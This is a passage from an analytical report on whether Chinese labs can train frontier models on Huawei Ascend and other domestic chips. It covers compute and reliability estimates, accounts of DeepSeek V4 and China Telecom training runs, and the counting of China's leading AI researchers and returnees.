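Operations needed: 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion = 6.8 × 10²⁴

Useful speed of 10,000 910Cs at 30% MFU: 10,000 × 780 trillion × 0.30 = 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

Time: 6.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ = 2.9 million seconds, or about 34 days

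With 6,000 chips, the number Huawei used for Pangu, the run would take 56 days. With 10,000 chips at half the MFU, it would take 68 days. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, failed experiments and some of the arithmetic in the model's attention layers, so the whole project needed more computing than these estimates cover. But a frontier lab could manage any of these schedules. Supply would not have been an obstacle either. By Epoch AI's figures, 10,000 chips are less than 2% of the 910Cs Huawei had made by the end of 2025.

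### Why reliability is the harder test

A calculation like this assumes that 10,000 chips work without interruption for a month. In pretraining, all the chips have to finish each step before any can start the next, so one failure can stop the whole cluster. The lab then has to replace the faulty part, reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since.

Suppose that a chip fails once in five years on average. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, a failure would occur about every 4.4 hours. If each failure delays the run by half an hour, the 34-day run takes about 38 days. If chips instead fail once a year, a failure occurs every 53 minutes of work, and the same run takes about 53 days with the same delay per failure. If the lab saves its progress less often than failures occur, the run may hardly advance. These failure rates are invented, but they show how a chip that seems reliable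 in a small inference service can cause serious problems in a large training cluster.

Nvidia's customers also lose time to slow periods after restarts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21%, which falls to 18% when these periods are included. An MFU figure from a short, smooth stretch of training on Ascend chips leaves out such losses.

Failures that don't stop the machine can be worse, because the lab may not notice them until they have damaged the model. Software can cause similar damage, as Z.ai found during GLM-5's reinforcement learning. GLM-5's attention mechanism picks out the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, and some fast routines for this can give slightly different results when run twice on the same data. With those routines, performance collapsed after a few training steps. Z.ai fixed the problem with a slower routine that always gives the same result. A lab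 that moves its training to Ascend has to replace or retest many such routines, and the effects of a flaw that hardly changes a single answer can build up over thousands of updates.

A lab would therefore need to publish more than a peak speed to prove it has trained a frontier model on Ascend. The most useful evidence would be the number of chips, the length of the run, how often the run stopped and how much progress it lost.

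### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 in two versions, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, in DeepSeek's tests, V4-Pro at its highest reasoning effort outperformed all earlier open models on reasoning benchmarks. DeepSeek gave Huawei and other Chinese companies early access so they could tune their products for the model. It did not give American chipmakers early access, although it had previously worked closely with Nvidia's engineers.

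Hours after the release, Huawei said that its Ascend 950 systems fully supported V4 and that its chips had done part of V4-Flash's training, Baptista reported for Reuters. A US official has said that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips to train V4. Both statements can be true, because Huawei's covers only the smaller version and doesn't specify which part of the training its chips did. That part could have been a large share of pretraining or a short round of fine-tuning at the end. If Huawei is right, V4-Flash is at least on the second step, but Huawei's statement is not evidence that it is on the fourth.

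Other accounts of the launch were also mostly about inference. He Hui, an analyst at the consultancy Omdia quoted in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*, said V4 shows that top Chinese models can now run on Chinese hardware. Chow and Chen, in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, wrote that the most advanced Chinese models still relied on American chips for training. Although the software was ready, DeepSeek warned that it could serve only a limited volume of requests until Huawei shipped 950PR systems in large numbers in the second half of the year.

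### Further training of V4-Pro

The most detailed public account of training on Ascend chips is *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), published in July by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. The team further trained all 1.6 trillion parameters of the finished V4-Pro on 910Cs to improve it at operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. Its average score on four tests rose from 70.16% to 77.33%.

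With the publicly available training recipe, MFU was only 11.67%. At that rate, the GLM-5 calculation above would give 87 days instead of 34. The team raised MFU to 34.22%, 2.93 times as high, after finding out what was taking up the training time.

Communication took up 52% of the chips' measured working time. Only about a seventh of that went to sending tokens to experts on other chips, because Huawei's 384-chip system has fast links. Most of the rest went to combining partial results and passing data between groups of chips that held different layers.

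The chip handled some calculations much more efficiently than others. Ordinary matrix multiplication kept its matrix cores busy at least 85% of the time, but V4's new form of attention ran far less efficiently. One routine, which works out how to adjust the attention layers, took 17% of all computing time, but the units doing its arithmetic were active for less than a tenth of that. The chip spent most of the routine's time fetching scattered data. Each training step also launched more than 200,000 small programs, over half of which finished within 20 microseconds, so the time spent starting them and moving their data mattered more than the time spent on arithmetic.

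The team made four main changes:

- It split each attention layer over two processors instead of four, which reduced the number of partial results to combine.
- It moved some of the training data for each parameter to the servers' ordinary memory and fetched it back in pieces while the chips were working on other pieces.
- It filled a pause before each exchange between experts with calculations that did not depend on the exchange.
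- It used an AI agent, AuraKernel, to rewrite the slowest routines, and it merged many of the small ones.

Memory limited how the team could train the model. Each half of a 910C has 64 GB, and training used up to 54.6 GB of it. The team rejected a scheduling method that overlaps more communication with computing because it would have nearly doubled the memory needed for parameters.

These results show that skilled engineers can get good speed from the 910C even with a model whose design doesn't suit it. They also show a problem DeepSeek might have faced with R2. Huawei's standard routines are fast, but a lab that invents a new kind of layer has to write its own, and until it does, the chip may run at a third of its potential speed.

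The project is still on the second step. Its long stability test ran the smaller V4-Flash on 128 processors for 800 training steps, far short of a month on 10,000 chips. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reported in June that, according to the Shenzhen government, a cluster of 1,000 910Cs had handled further training of V4-Pro. This was probably the same project or a closely related one. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) called the work a leap for self-reliance but noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

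### Inference at scale by the end of 2026

Some labs now routinely run models on Chinese chips. Z.ai said it served its GLM-5.3-Flash model entirely on a cluster of more than 100,000 domestic chips, at a cost per token comparable to that of Nvidia chips, according to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*. The model handled 62 trillion tokens during an anonymous trial on two foreign platforms. Z.ai would not identify the chip suppliers, so Huawei's share of the cluster is unknown. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported that the suppliers may include Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon.

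On 1 December DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve models on Ascend chips. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports operating data for prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens. Half of all answers began within 277 milliseconds, and a single user received 138 tokens per second. At off-peak prices, each card brought in about 118 yuan an hour. Even if these were 950DTs at 250,000 yuan each, three months of continuous use would cover a card's price, before electricity and other expenses.

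DeepSeek and Z.ai have specialists who can tune a model to a chip. Smaller companies depend on public software such as vLLM, a popular inference engine. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) finds that the version of vLLM for Huawei's Ascend chips still has only some of the features available for CUDA.

### China Telecom's larger model

The strongest evidence that a company other than Huawei has fully pretrained a model on Ascend chips comes from China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, released around the start of December 2026. The model has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion for each token. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that China Telecom pretrained the model on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs.

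China Telecom designed the model to suit the 910C, which is good at multiplying matrices but weaker at simpler operations on lists of numbers, and is short of memory bandwidth. The team therefore chose 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số*. It also used the fast links within each SuperPoD to spread out the parameters, so it no longer had to assign different layers to different groups of chips. This raised training speed by 16.1% and avoided one of the main delays the Shenzhen team had found with V4-Pro.

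In further tests on 1,024 processors, each training step initially took 31.8 seconds. Three software changes, tested separately, cut this time by 9.1%, 6.9% and 15.2%. The largest cut came from reorganising the calculations for sparse attention, again the part that runs least well on Ascend.

In late November, China Telecom livestreamed the status of more than 8,000 Ascend cards for three days while they trained a model. This openness is unusual, although three days is short compared with a full pretraining run. The company has not disclosed a failure rate.

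Xing4.1-Preview tied for third on agent tasks and came third in coding in SuperCLUE's November ranking of Chinese models, according to 聯合新聞網. This suggests it is close to the Chinese frontier on some tasks. But it has less than a fifth of V4-Pro's parameters and needs less than half of GLM-5's arithmetic per token, so it falls somewhat short of the fourth step. China Telecom says it is now training models with trillions of parameters on Ascend clusters.

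Other companies have trained models on Chinese chips without naming the maker. Chi and Xu report that Meituan fully trained its LongCat-2.0 model on 50,000 domestic cards in June, and that ByteDance's Seed division pretrained its open-weight Seed-OSS series on domestic chips. ByteDance described the work as preparation for larger models. Both cases suggest that pretraining on Chinese hardware is possible, but either company may have used chips from one of Huawei's competitors.

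### What DeepSeek and Alibaba are training now

DeepSeek intends to try training on Huawei chips again. Liang told investors that training on these and other domestic chips was one of the company's biggest strategic bets and had to succeed, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026), which cites The Information. He expected Huawei to deliver the chips between the fourth quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027.

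In November STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial outlet, reported that DeepSeek would train its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips (relayed by TechNode in *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The Ascend 950 would be the main training hardware, according to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026). If the plan goes ahead, V5 will be the first major DeepSeek model pretrained on Ascend from the start (*Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend*, 2026).

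These reports describe a plan for 2027 and do not support accounts that DeepSeek is already training V5 on Huawei chips. Liang also said DeepSeek was training a 2-trillion-parameter model, but The Standard does not report which chips it was using.

Mainland media calculated that a model of that size would need 50 to 60 trillion tokens and the computing power of 30,000 H100s, 60,000 910Cs or 30,000 Ascend 950s. The last figure treats the 950 as equal to an H100, which holds only if the H100s train in FP16 and the 950s in FP8. If both used FP8, DeepSeek would need about 59,000 Ascend 950s at the same utilization. Both figures are well below the 160,000 950DTs that DeepSeek reportedly plans to install in Inner Mongolia. If Huawei delivers them, training V5 will depend mainly on whether the chips and their software can run reliably for weeks.

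On 19 November Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), said the Qwen team was already training its next-generation model on chips from T-Head, Alibaba's own semiconductor subsidiary, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*. This is a stronger statement than the reports about V5, because it comes from a named executive on an earnings call and describes work in progress. But Wu did not say whether the chips were doing all or only part of the pretraining.

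The next-generation model Wu mentioned is probably a successor to Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba had formally launched three days earlier, according to IT之家's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026). T-Head's new V900 chip, which Alibaba says is three times as fast as its predecessor, the M890, will not enter mass production until the first quarter of 2027, so the training under way in November must have relied mainly on the M890 or older chips.

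## How many leading AI researchers China has

More leading AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, if "leading" means having a paper accepted at NeurIPS. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment's China centre, reports that about 41% of these researchers worked in China in 2025 and 34% in the United States. In 2022 the United States led by 46% to 27%. Such counts are good evidence of how many research scientists China trains and keeps, but weaker evidence of how many people there can build a frontier model.

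### How analysts count researchers

NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. Analysts sample the accepted papers and trace each author's first degree, graduate school and current employer. They treat the country of the first degree as the author's origin because public career histories rarely give a nationality. A Chinese citizen who went to college in California therefore counts as American.

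MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, started this series of counts. For the 2019 conference, it drew 175 papers at random and looked up all 675 authors on LinkedIn and personal websites. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes the 2022 sample of 186 papers with 867 authors. MacroPolo closed in 2025, but The Economist and Carnegie have each made a count for that year's conference.

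Carnegie's Damien Ma and Binyi Yang used data from OpenReview, the platform where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS and list their career histories. AI tools helped process the data and people checked the results, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). This method let them trace 10,280 authors. Their 2022 figures are based on 3,153 authors. Both samples are much larger than MacroPolo's.

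| Conference | Count | Authors traced | First degree in China | Working in China | Working in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MacroPolo | 675 | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | MacroPolo | 867 | 47% | 28% | 42% |
| 2022 | Carnegie | 3,153 | 46% | 27% | 46% |
| 2025 | The Economist | More than 4,000 | 51% | 37% | – |
| 2025 | Carnegie | 10,280 | 57% | 41% | 34% |

This section takes MacroPolo's workplace figures from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). MacroPolo counts doctoral students as working at the university where they study, and it includes Hong Kong in China.

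About 100 NeurIPS authors had first degrees from Chinese universities in 2009, or 14% of the total. By 2018 there were nearly 1,000, about a quarter of the total, according to MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem*.

### More graduates, and fewer who leave

The Economist found that the share of authors with a first degree from a Chinese university rose from 29% in 2019 to 51% in 2025, while the share with one from an American university fell from 20% to 12%. According to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, nine of the ten universities that had educated the most authors were Chinese. Tsinghua came first with about 4% of all authors. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the only American university in the group, was tenth with about 1%.

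China also keeps more of its graduates than it used to. The Economist put the share who stayed at 68% in 2025, up from 30% in 2019. Among those who had gone abroad for graduate school, the share who had returned rose from 12% to 28%. Carnegie similarly found that 69% of graduates were working in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. The 2019 figure is less certain. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 37% of the Chinese graduates in the 2019 sample were at Chinese institutions, so the increase since then may be smaller than The Economist reported.

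Most of the 68% stayed in China for graduate school. Around three-fifths of the Chinese graduates continued their studies at home, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, which means about two-fifths went abroad. If 28% of those who went abroad came back, they make up about 11 of the 68 percentage points. The other 57 points come from the three-fifths who stayed, so roughly 95% of that group must still be in China.

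The 95% figure probably overstates the share of researchers who stay in China, because it includes current doctoral students, who have not yet had to decide where to work. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, an early-stage data project that also uses OpenReview profiles, groups researchers by the year of their doctorate and finds that 79% of those with Chinese doctorates are now in China. That is still high, but it means about one in five left after China had paid for their whole education.

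Carnegie says more graduates are staying in China probably because its AI industry has more jobs and tighter US visa rules make it harder for Chinese science and engineering students to go to the United States. Most of those already in the United States have stayed there. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 of them from 2019 to 2025, and 87 remained.

China's universities built up some 2,000 AI degree programmes in the years before 2024. Ruihan Huang of MacroPolo told MIT Technology Review (2024) that this mattered because companies were growing fast enough to absorb the graduates. About 40% of Chinese university students study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, roughly twice the proportion in Western countries. The number of doctorates has also grown. The *China AI Atlas*, which covers researchers with papers at top conferences, includes 7.9 times as many people who finished doctorates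 in 2023 as in 2015. Among those who finished in 2025, 596 have Chinese doctorates. The atlas leaves out anyone without a suitable profile, so it doesn't count every AI doctorate China awarded.

### From shares to numbers of people

NeurIPS had 9,617 authors in 2022 and 25,677 in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. Carnegie's percentages don't show this growth. If they hold for all the authors, the totals are roughly as follows.

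| Authors | 2022 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 2,600 | 10,400 | 4 times |
| Working in the US | 4,500 | 8,800 | 2 times |

The United States therefore has about twice as many of these researchers as it had three years earlier, but its share fell by 12 points because China added far more.

Some of the growth in both countries reflects a wider definition of "leading", which now covers 25,000 people and no longer describes a small elite. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and, by Carnegie's count, 5,823 in 2025. Getting in has not become much easier, because submissions grew almost as fast. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives 21,575 submissions and 5,290 acceptances for 2025, a rate of 24.5%. Carnegie's higher figure probably includes the conference's smaller tracks.

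Carnegie also reports that, as of 2025, China had a net loss of 1,729 researchers and the United States a net gain of 2,145. Both figures count moves made in any year, including decades ago. China's loss is the difference between the 5,903 authors Carnegie traced who had Chinese first degrees and the roughly 4,170 who worked in China. China also attracts very few foreigners. Of the authors working there, 97% had taken their first degree in China, whereas only about a third of those working in the United States had an American one.

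The Economist projected that twice as many top researchers could work in China as in the United States by 2028 if the trends continue. In Carnegie's figures, another three years of change at the same pace would give China 54% and the United States 22%. But China has 57% of first degrees, so to reach 54% it would have to keep about 93% of its graduates or continue to increase its share of first degrees. This makes the projection a poor guide to where the steep recent trend will end.

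*New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) reports that Digital Science, a research technology company, put the number of active AI researchers in China at 30,000. According to City AM, that is more than the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe have combined. China's researchers are spread across many institutions, 156 of which each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024. Digital Science also found that 47% of the researchers were still students, compared with 30% in Western countries.

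Another, much higher count, by an office of the UN Industrial Development Organization and the Shenzhen firm Dongbi Data, put China's AI researchers at 52,000 in 2024, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2015. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) lists the largest employers: the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 3,453, Tsinghua with 2,667 and Peking University with 2,123. Tencent had 992 and Alibaba 633. Timing can't explain a gap as large as that between 30,000 and 52,000, so the two counts must use different definitions of an active AI researcher. Neither figure measures how many of these researchers are among the best.

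### How far to trust the samples

Co-authors often work in the same laboratory, so ten authors of one paper tell an analyst much less than ten authors of ten papers. This matters for the margin of error. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share being measured and n is the number of independent observations. For a share of 50%, counting MacroPolo's 867 authors as independent observations gives a margin of 3.3 percentage points, while counting its 186 papers gives 7.2 points. MacroPolo states a margin of 7 points, so it seems to have made the cautious choice of treating each paper as one observation.

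Even then, the 17-point rise in China's share of the workforce between 2019 and 2022 exceeds the margin of error, which is about 8 points when calculated from the number of papers. Smaller differences in the early samples, such as a few points between two countries, could easily be due to chance.

Carnegie's sample is so large that chance hardly matters, but it isn't random. It includes only people who kept their education and employment up to date on OpenReview, and it has too many academics and too few people from industry. Ma and Yang say this does not change the direction of the results for China and the United States, but a small US lead among the roughly 15,400 authors Carnegie could not trace would be enough to change it. If that lead were more than 4.3 points, the United States would still be ahead overall.

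The rankings of institutions show some sign of this bias. Carnegie ranks Peking University first, Tsinghua second and South Korea's KAIST third. AI World, a data project that looked at the affiliations on all NeurIPS 2025 papers, ranks Tsinghua first and Google second. The two rankings use different rules, but Google's absence from Carnegie's top three is consistent with a sample that has too few industry researchers.

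For 2022, Carnegie's method put China's share at 27%, close to the 28% in MacroPolo's hand-checked random sample, and gave the United States a higher share than MacroPolo did. So the OpenReview data did not exaggerate China's position that year. China was probably ahead in 2025, but the estimate of a six-point lead could be several points too high or too low.

Rankings that count papers rather than people depend on how the analyst divides the credit. Suppose the first of a paper's ten authors works at Stanford and the other nine work at Tsinghua. MacroPolo's fractional method gives Tsinghua 0.9 of a paper and Stanford 0.1. A count of affiliations gives each university one full paper, and a first-author count gives everything to Stanford. Counting affiliations favours institutions that collaborate widely, whichever country they are in. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) examined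 a chart that went viral that year and used this method for another AI conference. The chart's maker also published a first-author ranking.

### Why papers are a poor measure of frontier skill

Part of China's lead may come from a greater willingness to publish. Many Chinese universities count papers at a short list of top conferences when they award doctorates and promotions, which gives their researchers a strong reason to submit. Chinese labs also publish a good deal, and a member of Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the top papers at NeurIPS 2025. The leading American companies keep more of their work secret, so counts based on papers miss more of their staff.

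Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that companies contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024. Yet companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI identified in 2025, and academia produced one. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95, so outsiders cannot see much of the skill that went into them.

Training a frontier model also takes different skills from publishing at NeurIPS. A NeurIPS paper can present a new theorem, or an experiment that runs on a handful of chips. Training a frontier model takes people who can keep thousands of chips working for weeks, write fast low-level code and notice when a run is going wrong. Such people may have published little. The large number of students gives Chinese labs a steady supply of talented beginners, but beginners can gain experience in this work only with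 access to a large cluster.

The contributor lists that many developers publish with a new model would be a better sample, although few analysts have used them to compare countries. The Economist reported that about 15% of the team behind OpenAI's GPT-5 had Chinese degrees and that half the staff of Meta's new superintelligence lab were Chinese. It put the figure at about 35% for American AI institutions as a whole. Two leading American labs can therefore differ greatly from each other and from the average in the conference data.

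### What other measures show

China's position looks weaker on some of the more selective measures, although it has been improving on most of them.

| Measure | Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of authors chosen to give talks at NeurIPS | 2022 | 26% | 28% |
| 100 most-cited AI papers | 2021 | 33 | 64 |
| 100 most-cited AI papers | 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Share of all AI citations | 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
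| Notable AI models | 2025 | 30 | 50 |

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) uses researchers whose NeurIPS papers were selected for talks to represent the top 2% of the field. It covers all 955 of them in 2022, so the result has no sampling error. Only 26% had first degrees from China, up from about a tenth in 2019, compared with 47% of NeurIPS authors generally. The United States was by far the most common place for this group to work.

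China has also gained on the United States in the most-cited papers, where the American lead shrank from 31 papers to five in three years. A paper with authors in both countries counts once for each. Citations to recent papers are still accumulating, so the 2024 list could change.

Counts of all citations are less reliable. Stanford HAI gives China about a fifth of the citations to AI papers in 2024, while Digital Science gives it more than 40% of "citation attention". They use different databases, and Stanford HAI's doesn't list a country for 39% of publications. MacroPolo chose conference papers over citations partly because survey articles collect citations easily and groups of researchers can agree to cite one another. It also noted that China's share tends to rise when a study includes more papers and sets a lower threshold for citations.

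That pattern has at least one exception. The UN office and Dongbi Data ranked individual scientists by their high-impact papers, and half of their top 100 were in China. Another ten were of Chinese origin and worked in the United States, according to Peng's *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists*. Such a ranking can favour different countries from a list of the 100 most-cited papers, because scientists rank highly by producing many influential papers, whereas one very highly cited paper is enough to get onto the list.

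The *AI Index* also says the United States has more AI talent than any other country, with 220,520 authors and inventors. Its data on people excludes China, so it cannot show which of the two countries has more.

The count of notable models is the measure that most closely reflects the work of frontier labs. Alibaba released 11 in 2025, one fewer than Google, and DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax released 15 between them. But whether a model counts as notable depends partly on its developers' access to chips, so the American lead of 50 models to China's 30 does not measure talent alone.

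## Where lab staff trained and who returns to China

Over half of the DeepSeek authors whose careers researchers could trace have studied and worked only in China, compared with about a third of the company's core team. Most Chinese AI researchers who were in the United States in 2019 have stayed there. The few who went back include Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin.

### Who writes DeepSeek's papers

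The Hoover Institution (2026), a think tank at Stanford University, examined the 356 people named as authors on seven DeepSeek papers published between January 2024 and April 2026. This updated *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), which covered the first five papers. The 2025 study took career histories from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research that records the institutions authors list on their publications. An author has a "wholly Chinese career" if all of those institutions are Chinese.

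| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Wholly Chinese careers | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Average citations, authors with a US affiliation | About 2,200 | 4,108 |
| Core team (authors of every paper) | 31 | 31 |
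| Core team members with wholly Chinese careers | 14 | 10 |

The V3 paper lists 197 authors, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 labelled data, 17 worked in business and compliance, and two had mixed roles. In the 2025 study, 53 authors had links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation, but only 18 of them had worked at the academy itself rather than at one of its institutes. Peking University had 21 authors, Tsinghua 16, and Sun Yat-sen and Nanjing universities ten each.

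Zegart and Johnston used citation counts to challenge the idea that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced staff. They found that DeepSeek's core team had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 people credited in a report on OpenAI's o1 model. But this compares DeepSeek's most established people with OpenAI's whole team, and the median for all DeepSeek authors was only 249. The large increase in citations by 2026 doesn't settle the question either, because it partly reflects other researchers citing DeepSeek's own 2025 papers.

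The core team looks very stable. Anyone who wrote all seven papers also wrote the first five, so the 31 people in the update should be the same as in 2025. Some may have since left DeepSeek, because people can be listed as authors for work they did before leaving, and TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026) points to losses among the research staff.

### How home-grown is the company?

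Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* attributes DeepSeek's breakthrough to a team educated entirely in China and describes China's frontier AI as the work of people who never left the country. The second claim is wrong for Moonshot, whose founder took his doctorate in the United States. It is probably also wrong for much of DeepSeek's core team, since the Hoover Institution places only ten of the 31 in the wholly Chinese group.

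The claim about education is better supported. None of the 18 core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree, according to The Economist. At least six of them also belong to Hoover's core team. Zegart and Johnston list foreign affiliations for at least four of these six, including Carnegie Mellon for Qihao Zhu and the University of Michigan for Zhihong Shao.

Both accounts can be right, because a person can have a foreign affiliation without a foreign degree, or a degree without an affiliation. A student who spends a few months in an American laboratory and publishes a paper there acquires a US affiliation. Of the 49 authors with US affiliations in the 2025 study, 31 had them for only one year, which is too short for a doctorate. A person can also take a master's degree abroad without publishing anything, in which case OpenAlex has no record of their time there.

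DeepSeek's leading researchers seem to have trained mostly at Chinese universities, with some spending short periods abroad. The researchers with US experience are the most cited group, and the Hoover Institution argues that they brought American methods and credentials to China. Affiliations can show that these researchers were at an American laboratory, but not what they learned there or how much DeepSeek relied on it.

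### Namesakes and missing records

Some of the foreign careers probably belong to other people. Many different Chinese names look the same in Latin letters, so a catalogue can easily merge two researchers' papers into one profile. Zegart and Johnston's list of US institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. One core team member supposedly worked at Hoshi University in Japan and another at the British arm of Pharmaron, a drug research company. The records also show Liang Wenfeng, who built High-Flyer and DeepSeek in China, moving repeatedly between China and the United States.

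OpenAlex probably lists the wrong employer for some researchers. Everyone in the 2025 study had recently written papers for DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, yet OpenAlex placed 30 of the 201 outside China. Some may have been visitors or have changed jobs, but one listed employer is a hospital in Boston, which is unlikely to employ a DeepSeek engineer.

Fourteen members of DeepSeek's core team were listed with wholly Chinese careers in 2025, but only ten were a year later, although the team should consist of the same people. Four of them may have gained a foreign affiliation while working at DeepSeek, but more likely their profiles in the catalogue changed. The rise in the share of authors with US affiliations could have a similar cause.

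Profiles that merge researchers with the same name would make DeepSeek look less home-grown than it is, because one namesake abroad is enough to remove an author from the wholly Chinese group. They would also exaggerate the link between US experience and citations, since a merged profile has more citations and is more likely to include an American institution.

The 2026 study has no affiliations for 85 of the 356 authors. The home-grown share would be 65% if all 85 had wholly Chinese careers and 41% if none did. The higher end is more plausible. In 2025 the authors without affiliations had published only four or five papers each on average, which suggests that they were mostly junior staff.

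### Following 100 researchers from 2019

Of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors, 70.3% ended up in China. The Hoover Institution concludes that American institutions train researchers who then leave. The sample can show that DeepSeek benefits from returnees, but it can't show what share of Chinese researchers return, because it includes only people who wrote papers for a Chinese company and so leaves out nearly everyone who stayed in the United States. People in the sample who spent longer in the United States were no less likely to go back, but that finding also applies only to DeepSeek's authors, and just 13 of them had spent five years or more there.

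Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by starting with people who were in the United States and tracking them over time. They took all 100 researchers in MacroPolo's sample of NeurIPS 2019 authors who had undergraduate degrees from China and were studying or working at US institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

If the 100 researchers are a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals (by Wilson's method) are about 79% to 92% for the share who stayed and about 5% to 17% for the share who went to Chinese institutions. The true intervals are somewhat wider, because MacroPolo sampled papers rather than people. Sheehan and Zhuang also classified institutions by where they are headquartered, so a researcher who moved to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would apparently count as having stayed at an American institution.

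Even with these reservations, the study rules out a mass departure from this group. It lost 13% of its members over six years, or about 2.3% a year. The result is close to the historical pattern, in which around 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term. By 2025, 41 of the 87 worked for US companies and 40 were professors at US universities. The other six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research.

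### Why returns can rise while most people stay

The Economist put the share of foreign-trained Chinese researchers who had returned at 12% in 2019 and 28% in 2025, which seems to show the opposite, but the two figures come from different samples. MacroPolo drew the 2019 sample. The Economist drew the 2025 sample, which probably included many people who had only recently finished their studies. Both figures also cover people who had studied in any foreign country, not only the United States.

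Suppose 12% of those who finished their studies abroad before 2019 have returned to China, and 40% of those who finished later. If the later group makes up 57% of the authors, the overall share is 28%, even though no more of the earlier group have returned than before. The 40% and 57% are invented, but a shift of this kind is likely because the number of NeurIPS authors has grown so quickly. Established researchers have jobs, homes and often children in the United States, while new graduates have to choose where to work anyway.

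Fewer of China's new graduates may also be going to the United States. About 20% of Tsinghua's engineering graduates now apply for American doctorates, down from 50% before the pandemic, a university official said, according to VietNamNet's *Lý do các nhà khoa học AI hàng đầu ồ ạt rời*, which credits the Financial Times. This is one official's figure for one university, but US government data also show that the number of people from China living in the United States on student, work and similar visas fell each year from 2022 to 2024, as reported in Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*.

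The decline does not yet appear in the conference data. The Carnegie Endowment found that, among NeurIPS authors working in the United States, the share with Chinese first degrees rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. The total number of US-based authors roughly doubled in that time, so the number with Chinese first degrees must have more than doubled. The United States is therefore attracting a smaller share of a much larger group of Chinese researchers. EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* notes that many of these researchers chose to go to the United States years ago, before the latest visa restrictions and cuts in research funding. If those measures have reduced arrivals, the effect will take several years to appear in author counts.

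### Yang Zhilin and other senior returnees

Yang Zhilin is one of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who returned to China. He finished his first degree at Tsinghua in 2015, then earned a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon, where he was the lead author of widely cited papers with some of the field's most influential researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang date his return to 2023, when he founded Moonshot. By late 2025, the company had raised more than a billion dollars, and many American start-ups were building products on its Kimi models and other open-weight models from China.

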